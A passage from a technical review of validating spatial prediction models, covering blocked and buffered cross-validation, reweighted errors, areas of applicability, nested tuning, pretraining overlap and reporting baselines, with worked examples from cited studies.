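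People most often recommend blocking for the new-region design, but there the blocked estimate was too optimistic. The blocks and the matched folds created much longer test distances than random folds did, but every test point still came from the sampled region. A model can predict well in a distant part of the sampled forest and still fail in a region whose climate or soils are absent from the training data. The estimates came closer to the truth when the team counted only places whose predictor values resembled the training data. Blocked error is therefore not a safe upper limit on error in a new region, although many readers of such studies probably treat it as one.

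### What distance leaves out

Matched folds can only test a model at distances that occur between samples. If all the samples come from one cluster 20 km wide, no split can test the model at 200 km. Meyer and Pebesma add that a few clusters are not much better than one. Suppose 10,000 samples come from four clusters. Every long-distance test then involves predicting one cluster from some of the others, so the result depends on how those four happen to differ. Extra samples from the same clusters would make the estimate look more precise without adding much information about long distances.

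Geographic distance is also only a rough guide to how hard prediction will be, so the CAST package has an experimental version of kNNDM that measures distance in predictor values instead. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) uses a classifier trained to distinguish the samples from the prediction locations by their predictor values. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two sets are alike. The better it does, the less useful a test on the samples is for judging the map.

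Neither version of NNDM accounts for where on the map a distance occurs or in which direction, so folds that match the distribution of distances at the place of use can still produce a different distribution of errors.

The estimate also applies only to the area that was mapped. If someone later uses the same model for a larger area, the prediction distances change and the modeller has to form new folds. Using only part of the map causes a similar problem. If a national map has a well-sampled south and an almost unsampled north, matched folds may give the right average error for the country, but a northern district that plans its forestry with the map will probably face much larger errors.

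If a model will be used in a new region, a few measurements from that region test it better than any way of splitting the old data. Fifty randomly chosen plots there would give the RMSE to within about 20%, if the errors are roughly normal. That is far too few plots to train most models, but enough to show whether the blocked estimate was badly wrong.

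## Reweighting held-out errors and marking where the estimate applies

A modeller can weight the held-out errors instead of rearranging the folds to resemble the places where the model will predict. Errors from conditions that are common on the map but rare in the sample then count for more. Unlike distance-matched folds, weighting can correct for uneven sampling of habitats as well as uneven distances. However, it can't supply errors for conditions that nobody sampled, so it helps to also mark the parts of the map where the estimate does not apply.

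### Importance weights

Let p_sample(x) be the density of the predictor values x in the sample and p_use(x) their density over the prediction domain. The importance-weighted estimate is

estimated error = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ, with wᵢ = p_use(xᵢ) / p_sample(xᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on held-out observation i. Suppose a region is mostly grassland, but 80 of a team's 100 plots are in forest:

| Habitat | Share of sample | Share of map | Weight | Mean squared error |
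|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Grassland | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The plain average of the squared errors is 0.28. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is the correct figure for a map with these shares.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 20 grassland plots now determine most of the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 39 here instead of 100.

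Now suppose all 100 plots are in forest. The weight for grassland would be 0.7 divided by zero, and no errors were measured there to weight. The forest weight is 0.3, so the formula gives 0.06, as if the model made no errors in grassland. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 would give 0.2, the forest error. The true figure is probably above 0.48, since the model has never trained on grassland.

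Reweighting also works only if the held-out errors in each habitat are typical of that habitat across the map. If all 20 grassland plots are in one valley, random folds test each plot with a model trained on nearby plots, so the weight of 3.5 multiplies an error that is too small.

### Weighting by sampling density

The simplest weights for clustered samples use only the locations. In their study of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, de Bruin and colleagues estimated the density of samples around each point with a kernel smoother, which counts nearby samples and gives closer ones more weight. They then weighted the squared errors from ordinary random folds by the inverse of that density:

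RMSE = √[Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ]

Their moderately clustered design drew half of its 5,000 samples from 20 of 100 compact zones. If the zones are equal in size, an error from the other 80 zones should get four times the weight of an error from those 20. The strongly clustered design drew 90% of its samples from ten zones, which raises the ratio of weights to 81, and weighting the errors this way reduces the effective sample size to about 620.

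They also tried two geostatistical methods, which fit a variogram to the held-out errors and simulate 500 complete maps of error consistent with them. The RMSE is the average over the simulated maps. One version assumes that errors have the same spread everywhere, and the other lets the spread vary with sampling density.

When the samples were random or evenly spread, the weighted, geostatistical and unweighted random-fold estimates were nearly always within 10% of the true RMSE. For clustered samples without large gaps, density weighting and the varying-spread version had the least bias. Under strong clustering, both estimates were still clearly too optimistic, especially for soil carbon. De Bruin and colleagues recommend density weighting for moderately clustered samples because it is simpler than the geostatistical version and about as accurate.

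Both methods failed on the design that left most of the map with no samples, and so with no errors to weight. Far from any sample, the geostatistical methods can only assign the average error of the sampled areas. In one sample from this design, the biomass residuals had almost no spatial structure, so their variogram did not show that the model predicted poorly elsewhere.

### Adding a buffer

If a model will predict in a separate region, the held-out errors need to come from points far from the training data before they are weighted. In *Cross-validation for Geospatial Data*, Wang, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) therefore combine importance weights with buffered cross-validation. One version uses buffered leave-one-out and multiplies each loss by the test observation's density ratio before averaging. They prove that the estimate is unbiased in large samples if the relationship between predictors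 and response is the same in both regions.

They tested it on simulated landscapes of 60 by 60 cells with 1,800 training points. The response depended on two predictors and their product, but the regression left out the product. In the main test, the new region had the same average conditions as the training region but half the variance in each predictor. The table shows the average bias in estimated RMSE for three autocorrelation ranges:

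| Scheme | 4 cells | 8 cells | 12 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.488 | 0.460 | 0.443 |
| Blocks | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.522 |
| Blocks with a buffer | 0.506 | 0.532 | 0.604 |
| Random folds with weights | −0.002 | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| Buffer and weights | 0.006 | −0.035 | 0.007 |

The unweighted schemes overstated the error because the new region was easier to predict. The missing product contributes an RMSE of about 1 in the training region but 0.5 in the new one, and this difference accounts for nearly all the bias under random folds. A buffer alone made the estimate slightly worse.

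This test suits weighting well because every condition in the new region was also common in the training data. All the estimates got worse when the conditions in the two regions overlapped only partly, and the team left out cases with no overlap. Weighting also does some harm when it isn't needed. When training and test points were interspersed and had the same conditions, unweighted random folds gave almost unbiased estimates, but adding estimated weights made them understate the RMSE by 0.04 to 0.06.

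Results on real data were mixed. In *Model Evaluation for Geospatial Problems*, a short version of the study, Wang, Hallman and colleagues used five classifiers to predict where hermit warblers occur in a separate part of Oregon. The classifiers misclassified 24% to 26% of the test sites. Random folds had given estimated error rates of 17% to 19%, and the buffered weighted method had given 22% to 26%.

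In California, a random forest trained on house prices in the south and centre had an RMSE of 0.48 in the far north. Random folds estimated 0.68 and the new method 0.43. For the San Francisco Bay Area, the true RMSE was 0.72 and random folds were closer, estimating 0.66 while the new method estimated 0.82. Across the housing data and a set of Alaskan bird surveys, the new method was the most accurate in only 4 of 15 cases. With the best buffer widths it would have been the most accurate in 10, but the team found those widths only by looking at the test results.

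### Weighting by predictors and distance

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, include distance in the weights themselves. They describe each prediction by its predictor values and its distance to the nearest training point, and weight the held-out errors so that both resemble the map. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run buffered leave-one-out with many different radii, so that the same observation serves as a test at several distances. Keep most of the training data each time, for example at least 80%.
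2. Divide each predictor, and the distance, into a few classes, and calculate the share of the map in each class.
3. Adjust the weights until the weighted tests have the same shares. Survey statisticians call this raking.

Raking avoids estimating a density in many dimensions, but it matches each variable separately. If 90% of a map is rural and 40% is far from any station, the weighted tests will match those two shares, but the share that is both rural and far from a station may still be wrong.

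In simulations with 200 observations, the noise variance rose fourfold from west to east. Random folds understated the error when samples were clustered or concentrated at one end of this gradient. Distance-matched folds corrected the bias for clustered samples but not for samples concentrated at one end, whose conditions were also unrepresentative. Only weighted estimates based on buffered tests were nearly unbiased in every design. Weights from logistic regression did about as well as weights from raking, so covering both conditions and distances seems to matter more than the weighting method.

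They also mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. The weighted RMSE was typically 15% to 35% lower than the unweighted estimates, including those from random folds. Clustered sampling usually makes random folds too optimistic, but here most stations are in cities, where pollution varies more and is harder to predict. Residuals from a linear model had three times as much variance in urban areas as in rural ones. Most of the map is rural, so its average error should be lower than the average error at the stations.

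That explanation is convincing, but the direction of the correction is more certain than its size, because nobody knows the map's true error and the effective sample size was only 63. If the errors are roughly normal, an RMSE based on 63 independent errors has a margin of error of about 17% either way.

### Estimates that become exact as data accumulate

Importance weighting usually treats prediction sites as random draws from a distribution. Often they are a fixed grid or a few particular cities, and a density ratio makes little sense for a single city. For such cases, Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, propose that an estimate should at least converge to the true average error at the chosen sites, whatever those sites are, as validation data fill the region more densely. They assume that the model is already fitted and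 that the validation data were not used to build it.

They prove that two common estimates can fail this requirement:

- **The plain hold-out average** is the same whichever sites the user cares about. Suppose a model's error is 0.2 in lowlands and 0.6 in mountains, and 90% of validation data always come from lowlands. The average approaches 0.24 however much data arrive, even if all the sites of interest are in the mountains.
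- **The one-nearest-neighbour estimate** gives each site the loss at the closest validation point. With a single site, this is one noisy loss. More data bring the validation point closer but do not reduce the noise.

Averaging over the k nearest validation points reduces the noise but brings in more distant points. Choosing k from the number of validation points alone isn't enough, because points may accumulate slowly around the site of interest. Burt and colleagues therefore choose k from the points' locations and prove that this version passes.

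The proof requires the expected loss e(s) to vary smoothly over space:

|e(s) − e(s′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. It also assumes that the loss has a maximum, Δ, and that noise is independent between observations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by no more than

Lρₖ + Δ√[½ ln(2/δ)] × √(Σw²)

where ρₖ is the largest distance from any site of interest to its k-th nearest validation point, and w are the weights on the validation losses, which add up to 1. The first term limits the bias from using distant points and the second limits the noise. The method picks the k with the smallest total, trying only powers of two.

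For example, take one site in the middle of a square region 1 unit wide, with 1,000 evenly scattered validation points, L = Δ = 1 and δ = 0.1. Each neighbour has weight 1/k, so the bound is roughly:

| k | Distance term | Noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The method would average the 64 nearest losses. A guarantee of 0.30 is weak when the loss can't exceed 1, but the method only uses the bound to choose a sensible k. L is usually unknown, and Burt and colleagues set it to 1. The chosen k then depends on the units of distance, so a modeller should check whether other values of L change the answer.

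They tried the three estimates on several sets of real data:

| Task | Plain average | One neighbour | Adaptive k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature in five US cities, with resampled errors | Slightly the best | Very variable | Close to the best |
| Flat prices in London, from a model trained on the rest of England and Wales | Much too low | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| January wind speed at Chicago O'Hare airport | Strongly biased | Very variable | Little bias or variation |

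The adaptive estimate was the only one that never did badly, though it was not always the best. The wind model used decision trees, whose predictions jump at thresholds and so, strictly speaking, violate the smoothness assumption. The good result for that model suggests that the method can tolerate some violation.

The London test succeeded partly because the validation data included 21,179 London sales. Without them, the nearest validation points would have been outside the city, where the model was more accurate. Burt and colleagues say their requirement does not cover predictions far from the observed data, which need separate treatment.

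### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, offer a way to mark where a cross-validated error stops applying. Their area of applicability is the part of a map where the model's error should, on average, match the cross-validation estimate. They define it using a dissimilarity index, which measures how different a place's predictor values are from the training data:

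1. Scale each predictor to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the trained model, so that differences in irrelevant predictors hardly count.
3. Find the distance d in these scaled values from the new place to the most similar training point.
4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

Suppose temperature has an importance of 3 and rainfall 1, and a place differs from its most similar training point by one standard deviation in each. Then d = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. If the average distance between training points is 4, the index is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. An index of 0 means that some training point has identical predictor values.

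The threshold comes from the cross-validation folds. For each training point, the modeller computes the index using only training points in other folds, to measure how unfamiliar the test cases were. The 2020 version of *Predicting into unknown space?* sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. The 2021 journal version uses the maximum after removing outliers, as does the May 2026 manual for the CAST package on R-universe.

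Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after running 972 simulations with randomly placed samples. On average, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validated error by 0.002. In one example with 50 samples across Europe, the cross-validated RMSE was 0.08, while the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The places with the least familiar conditions included the Alps and the west coast of Norway.

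Random folds produce a smaller area when samples are clustered. A held-out point then usually has a neighbour from its own cluster in another fold, with nearly the same predictor values, so the index is tiny and the threshold is low. Meyer and Pebesma demonstrated this with 50 clusters of ten points:

| Folds | Cross-validated RMSE | Area of applicability | True RMSE inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
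| Random | 0.021 | Smaller | 0.024 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.039 | Larger | 0.043 |

Both estimates were about right for their own areas. Reporting the random-fold error of 0.021 for the whole map would be misleading, as would reporting it for the larger area from spatial folds.

The simulated response was a direct function of some of the predictors, so unfamiliar conditions were the main cause of error. With real data, the index will track the error less closely. The error at a place outside the area isn't necessarily large, but the cross-validation didn't test it.

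A single unusual training point can make a whole set of conditions count as familiar, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* recommends also mapping how many training points lie within the threshold of each location. The package can also estimate a separate error for each pixel by fitting a curve that relates held-out error to the index. These estimates are more informative than a single boundary because error seldom rises abruptly at the threshold.

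The index depends entirely on the predictors in the model. If a modeller drops soil type, places with unfamiliar soils may move inside the area without becoming easier to predict. The index also can't detect concept shift. In the antelope example, a year with 500 mm of rain would still have an index near zero after farmers fenced off the river, so the map would mark the prediction as safe. Reweighting the old errors wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they all come from years before the fence.

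## Tuning, comparing and reporting models with blocked splits

Most models have settings that the modeller chooses before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. Modellers usually tune these by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best cross-validated score. If a model needs a blocked test, its tuning usually needs blocked splits too, because a setting that works well 2 km from the training data may work badly 60 km away.

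### Nested cross-validation

The best of 50 scores is partly luck, so it overstates how well the winning setting will do on new data. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the setting on one group of folds and measuring the error on another:

1. Divide the data into outer folds made of whole blocks, and set one aside as the test fold.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds, also made of whole blocks.
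3. For each candidate setting, train on all but one inner fold, score the model on the one left out, and repeat for every inner fold.
4. Pick the setting with the best average score.
5. Train a model with that setting on all the inner folds, leaving out any data within the buffer around the test fold.
6. Predict the test fold and store the predictions.
7. Repeat for every outer fold.

With six outer folds, five inner folds and 50 settings, this requires training 6 × (50 × 5 + 1) = 1,506 models. The selected setting may well differ between outer folds, which isn't a problem because the result measures the whole procedure, including tuning. To produce a model for practical use, the modeller tunes once more on all six folds, then trains on all the data with the best setting.

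Tuning on random inner folds can select a value that performs badly in a blocked outer test. Suppose the modeller tunes c in the one-neighbour formula from earlier, which predicts the mean plus a fraction c of the neighbour's departure from the mean. With random inner folds, the neighbour is about 2 km away and the best c is 0.95. If the nearest training point in the outer test is 60 km away, that c gives an error variance of 1.48, worse than the 1 from always predicting the mean. Tuning on inner folds with a similar 60 km gap would have given c = 0.22 and an error variance of 0.95.

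The outer test gives the correct error for the tuned model, 1.48, but the modeller has still ended up with the wrong model and may reject a method that only needed a different setting. The same can happen on a smaller scale if the outer folds have a buffer and the inner ones don't.

Blocked tuning isn't always enough either. In the Baltic Sea study, even large blocks tended to favour an over-complex model that used coordinates.

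### What tuning comparisons have found

Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues (2018), in *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models*, ran an early comparison of random and blocked tuning. They predicted which of 926 pines in the Basque Country had a fungal disease, using 11 variables such as temperature, soil type and tree age. For the blocked tests they grouped the trees into five clusters by location, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The table shows the average AUC:

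| Model | Random test, random tuning | Blocked test, random tuning | Blocked test, blocked tuning | Blocked test, no tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.908 | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.583 |
| Random forest | 0.912 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Support vector machine | 0.878 | 0.563 | 0.650 | 0.573 |
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 0.872 | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.635 |

Only the support vector machine clearly gained from blocked tuning. Random tuning left it slightly worse than no tuning. The random forest scored the same with either method, although blocked tuning mostly picked a different setting. Boosted trees and nearest neighbours scored about 0.03 better with random tuning.

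Schratz and colleagues suggest that models tuned on random folds can exploit the autocorrelation that remains between training and test data. This is plausible because their clusters had no buffer. Another possibility is that scores from a few inner clusters are noisy, so the setting that scores best is often not the best one. They recommend blocked tuning anyway. I would recommend it less strongly, because the argument for it is sound but this table is weak evidence.

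The choice of test mattered much more than the choice of tuning. The random forest would have ranked first under random folds, with an AUC of 0.912. In the blocked test, a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve to each predictor, ranked first with an AUC of 0.708.

Later work has shown that the choice of folds changes the selected model, but it has not shown which choice is better. In *Cross-validation matters in species distribution models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned models of where 60 species of goatfish live, once with random folds and once with blocks. The selected settings differed for 57 of the species. Models tuned with blocks predicted about 9% more suitable habitat on average. The predicted number of species differed in 54% of the places where at least one version predicted any goatfish, but both versions predicted the most species in the waters between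 Southeast Asia and Australia.

Huang and colleagues scored the models with the Boyce index, which measures how well predicted suitability agrees with recorded occurrences and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.841 with random folds and 0.752 with blocks. If each model was scored on its own kind of fold, as seems likely, the gap may exist only because random folds are an easier test. Huang and colleagues had no independent records, so they could not tell which models would transfer better. They advise modellers to repeat the work with the other kind of fold and see how much the predictions change.

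### Old-growth forest in the Carpathians

When comparing models, as when tuning them, the best choice may depend on the distance between training and test data. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a pretrained model produces to summarise satellite data for each patch of ground. The team compared two sets of embeddings, AlphaEarth and TESSERA, with ordinary features from the Sentinel satellites. One team member, Srinivasan Keshav, also helped develop TESSERA.

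The task was to recognise old-growth forest in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. The labels covered 1,016 parcels that experts had confirmed as virgin or nearly virgin forest and 3,837 parcels with an average tree age of at most 80 years. The main score was PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the old-growth parcels with few false alarms. A model with no skill would score about 0.21, the share of old-growth parcels, and a perfect one would score 1.

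Every model except a coordinates-only control used six variables describing terrain and distance to roads and paths. The team added 22 Sentinel features, 64 AlphaEarth numbers or 128 TESSERA numbers to these, and trained boosted trees on each set.

They cut the region into six folds of similar area, keeping parcels that touched in the same fold. The median distance between parcels in different folds was 22 to 34 km, well above the labels' autocorrelation range of about 7 km. Parcels on either side of a fold border could still be close, however. For each test fold, they tuned the trees on the other five folds, trying 50 settings. They then retrained the chosen models without parcels within 10 or 20 km of the test fold.

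| Features | PR-AUC, no buffer | PR-AUC, 10 km buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 0.347 | 0.233 |
| Terrain and access | 0.548 | 0.475 |
| With Sentinel features | 0.765 | 0.684 |
| With AlphaEarth | 0.765 | 0.701 |
| With TESSERA | 0.840 | 0.727 |

For the uncertainty, the team divided the region into 20 blocks and drew 20 of them with replacement, 5,000 times, recomputing the scores each time. Drawing whole blocks matters because errors on neighbouring parcels tend to be alike. They compared two models on the same draws, which gave these leads and 95% intervals:

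| Comparison | No buffer | 10 km buffer | 20 km buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESSERA over Sentinel | 0.075 (0.046 to 0.109) | 0.043 (−0.011 to 0.106) | 0.092 (0.054 to 0.123) |
| TESSERA over AlphaEarth | 0.075 (0.036 to 0.122) | 0.026 (−0.041 to 0.099) | 0.053 (0.002 to 0.097) |
| AlphaEarth over Sentinel | 0.000 (−0.046 to 0.047) | 0.018 (−0.026 to 0.064) | 0.039 (0.001 to 0.078) |

The safest conclusion is that satellite data help. With a 10 km buffer, each of the three kinds raised the terrain and access model's score by 0.21 to 0.25, and the intervals for these gains were well above zero.

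TESSERA's lead is harder to interpret. With a 10 km buffer, the intervals include both zero and the whole of the original lead, so we can't tell from this test whether the lead shrank. With a 20 km buffer, the lead reappeared. Ratsakatika and colleagues preferred the 10 km result because buffers of 16 km or more left less than a fifth of the training data in at least one fold. That is a good reason to distrust the 20 km figures, but not to ignore them.

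Much of the narrowing in TESSERA's lead over Sentinel came from one fold, where adding the 10 km buffer lowered TESSERA's score from 0.790 to 0.427 and Sentinel's from 0.648 to 0.460. Averaged over the other five folds, TESSERA's lead was 0.070 with or without the buffer. TESSERA may fail in some unfamiliar landscapes, or that fold may be unusual. Distinguishing between these explanations would require tests in more regions.

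The team also checked why scores fell. Removing half the parcels at random lowered the score by less than 0.04, so the size of the training set mattered little. Compared with random removal, the buffered scores kept falling until the buffer reached 8 to 10 km. The coordinates-only model lost its skill at about 9 km. These results suggest that scores fell because the buffer removed nearby parcels from the training set, and they support a buffer of roughly 10 km.

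One weakness is that the team did not retune with the buffer in place. They argue that the best settings all scored about the same, but they measured this on inner folds without a buffer.

For their own map of the region, they used the TESSERA model and the unbuffered estimate, because the unlabelled parcels lie among the labelled ones. That seems right to me. The buffered scores are for people who want to use the method in other mountains.

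### Pretrained models and the held-out region

Blocks and buffers separate training labels from test labels, but a pretrained model has also trained on unlabelled images, which may include images of the test region. For example, if a model was pretrained on images of Romania's forests, holding out the labels for those forests does not remove the images from its pretraining data.

If the pretraining data include images of the test region, the test is still fair when the goal is to map unlabelled regions that pretraining also covered. The overlap weakens claims about places, years or sensors that pretraining did not cover. It also weakens the claim that one model has a better design than another if only one of them trained on the test region's images.

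For example, *AEF-Econ*, the study of Chinese cities, predicts 14 quantities, from vegetation to house prices, with linear regression. With AlphaEarth alone, the average R² was 0.635 for random splits within cities, 0.301 for cities in new regions and 0.160 for cities in a new tier (level of economic importance). The team then combined AlphaEarth with population, night lights, shops and other data in a new pretrained model, which reached 0.848 for new regions and 0.693 for new tiers.

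The new model was pretrained on data from all 36 cities, including the test cities. Its inputs also included some of the quantities it was tested on, such as population and night lights. The team says it included these deliberately, to check whether the model retains what it is given. A high score for population therefore doesn't show that the model could estimate population where nobody has counted it.

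As a simpler baseline, the same study used linear regression on the combined data, without the new pretraining, and it reached 0.772 for new regions. Adding data therefore accounts for 0.471 of the improvement over AlphaEarth alone, which leaves only 0.076 for the new pretraining. Overlap with the test cities could explain some of that 0.076, but not the 0.471 gained by adding data.

Driving models provide more direct evidence that networks can memorise places. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares models trained on routes through the test locations with models trained elsewhere. The first group drew road layouts that no camera could see at the time, including a junction at the edge of the map. Two of the models use only the current camera frame, so they must have learned these layouts in training. However, these models trained on labelled maps of the locations, and pretraining on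 unlabelled images may lead to weaker memorisation.

Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, provide some evidence against a large effect from pretraining on images of the test region. They pretrained models on images from the whole world or from single continents, and tested them both globally and continent by continent. Pretraining on Europe worked best, even for tests on other continents. If familiarity with the test region were the main benefit of pretraining, pretraining on the test continent should have worked best. But a continent is a very coarse unit, and the result doesn't show what happens when the pretraining set includes the exact test area.

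*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the advantage of geospatial foundation models over ordinary image models shrank or vanished once the pretraining data and image sizes were comparable. It recommends controls whenever a paper credits a gain to a new design. For overlap between the pretraining data and the test region, the obvious control is to pretrain the same model twice on equally many images, with and without images of that region. This takes a lot of compute, but a small version of the model might be enough to show whether the effect matters.

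Users who can't repeat the pretraining can still test how far labels transfer. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), which draws on a global crop-mapping project, recommends stating a hypothesis and then withholding the labels of whole regions or countries. Adding local labels back a few at a time shows how many a new region would need.

### Pooled scores, fold scores and R²

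A modeller can pool the predictions from all folds and compute one score, or score each fold and average the results. In the old-growth study, TESSERA's PR-AUC with the 10 km buffer was 0.727 pooled and 0.776 averaged over folds. Pooling ranks predictions from different models together, and one model may give generally higher predictions than another. Averaging avoids this problem but gives every fold the same weight. PR-AUC also depends on the share of old-growth parcels, which varied between folds from 14% to 29%. It makes sense to report both the pooled and average scores, along with the score for each fold.

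R² is especially sensitive to this choice, because it divides the error by the spread of the observations. Suppose a model is equally accurate in two regions of the same size:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the outcome | 30 | 20 |
| Variance of the outcome | 20 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | 4 | 4 |
| R² | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The average R² across the two regions is 0.50. Pooling the data raises it to 0.89 with the same errors, because the difference between the two means adds 25 to the overall variance. Someone with data only from region A would have guessed 30 everywhere in region B, with a mean squared error of 105, so the model is more useful in region B than its R² of 0.20 there might suggest.

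For this reason, RMSE should always accompany R². The mean-only model used for comparison should also use the mean of the training data, since nobody knows the mean of the test region in advance.

Rank correlation can show what kind of error causes a low R². In *AEF-Econ*, AlphaEarth's R² was lower for new tiers than for new regions, but its rank correlation was higher (0.692 against 0.628). The regressions apparently ranked places more accurately in the new tiers but predicted their levels or spread less accurately. A few local measurements might correct errors in level or spread.

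These averages also depend on how the team handled failures. R² has no lower limit, and for house prices it fell to −14.4 in one version of the new-tier test. The team counted anything below −1 as −1 when averaging. Without this rule, house prices alone would have lowered the average of the 14 quantities by almost 1. The rule is reasonable because the team also reports the original values. The new-tier average also gives Lhasa, a tier by itself, as much weight as 17 second-tier cities.

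### Uncertainty with few blocks

A study with 5,000 parcels in six folds gives much less information about new regions than 5,000 independent parcels would. With the 10 km buffer, TESSERA's fold scores ranged from 0.427 to 0.925. If the folds were independent, a standard 95% interval for the mean score would be about 0.776 ± 0.19. The folds share most of their training data, so this interval is only a rough guide.

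Comparisons are more precise when both models use the same folds, because a hard region lowers both scores. TESSERA's average lead over Sentinel across the six folds was 0.053, with an interval of roughly ± 0.06. Resampling blocks gave a similar interval.

Resampling blocks requires choosing how many to cut. Ratsakatika and colleagues tried between 6 and 30 blocks for the unbuffered TESSERA score, and the interval's width stayed between 0.085 and 0.103. However, this method keeps the trained models fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on other parcels. It also doesn't account for differences between this mountain range and others.

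### Baselines

Comparison with a mean-only model shows whether the predictors help at all. A coordinates-only model shows how much of the score a model can get from location alone. In the old-growth study, it scored 0.347 without a buffer, well above 0.21, which suggested that the blocks alone had not separated the data. A much worse sign came from the African biomass study, where a coordinates-only model did about as well as the full one.

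Forecasts need a last-value baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one known. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.8, this gives an R² of 0.6 for the next day without any training, so a forecasting model with an R² of 0.6 would be no better than the baseline. Five days ahead, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the last value does worse than the mean, so it is best to include both the last value and the mean as baselines. For data with a weekly or yearly cycle, the value from a week or a year ago may be a stronger baseline.

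Every baseline must be tested with the same gap as the model. A last-value forecast that uses yesterday's figure is not a fair baseline for a model whose data stop a week earlier.

### Judging a published result

Nowosad and colleagues call for standard reporting protocols for spatial prediction. Until one is in general use, a reader can look for the following:

- **The job the test imitates.** The paper should say whether the model will fill gaps, predict new regions or forecast, and the folds should match.
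- **Block and gap sizes against the range.** Look for the autocorrelation range and the variable it came from. A block only as wide as the range needs a buffer.
- **Distances in the test against distances in use.** The useful figures are the distances from test points to their nearest training points, next to the same distances for the places where people will use the model.
- **Training data lost.** If the buffer removed most of the data, look for a control with the same amount removed at random.
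- **Where tuning happened.** The test fold should play no part in choosing settings or predictors, and the inner folds should have similar gaps to the outer ones. Preprocessing shouldn't draw on later dates either.
- **What pretraining used.** For a pretrained model, check whether its images cover the test region and period, and whether any test label was also an input.
- **The spread between folds.** Five or six scores in a table tell more than an average to three decimal places. If one fold decides the ranking, the ranking is weak.
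- **Baselines.** A paper that reports an R² of 0.6 with no mean-only, coordinates-only or last-value model beside it hasn't yet shown that its predictors are worth collecting.
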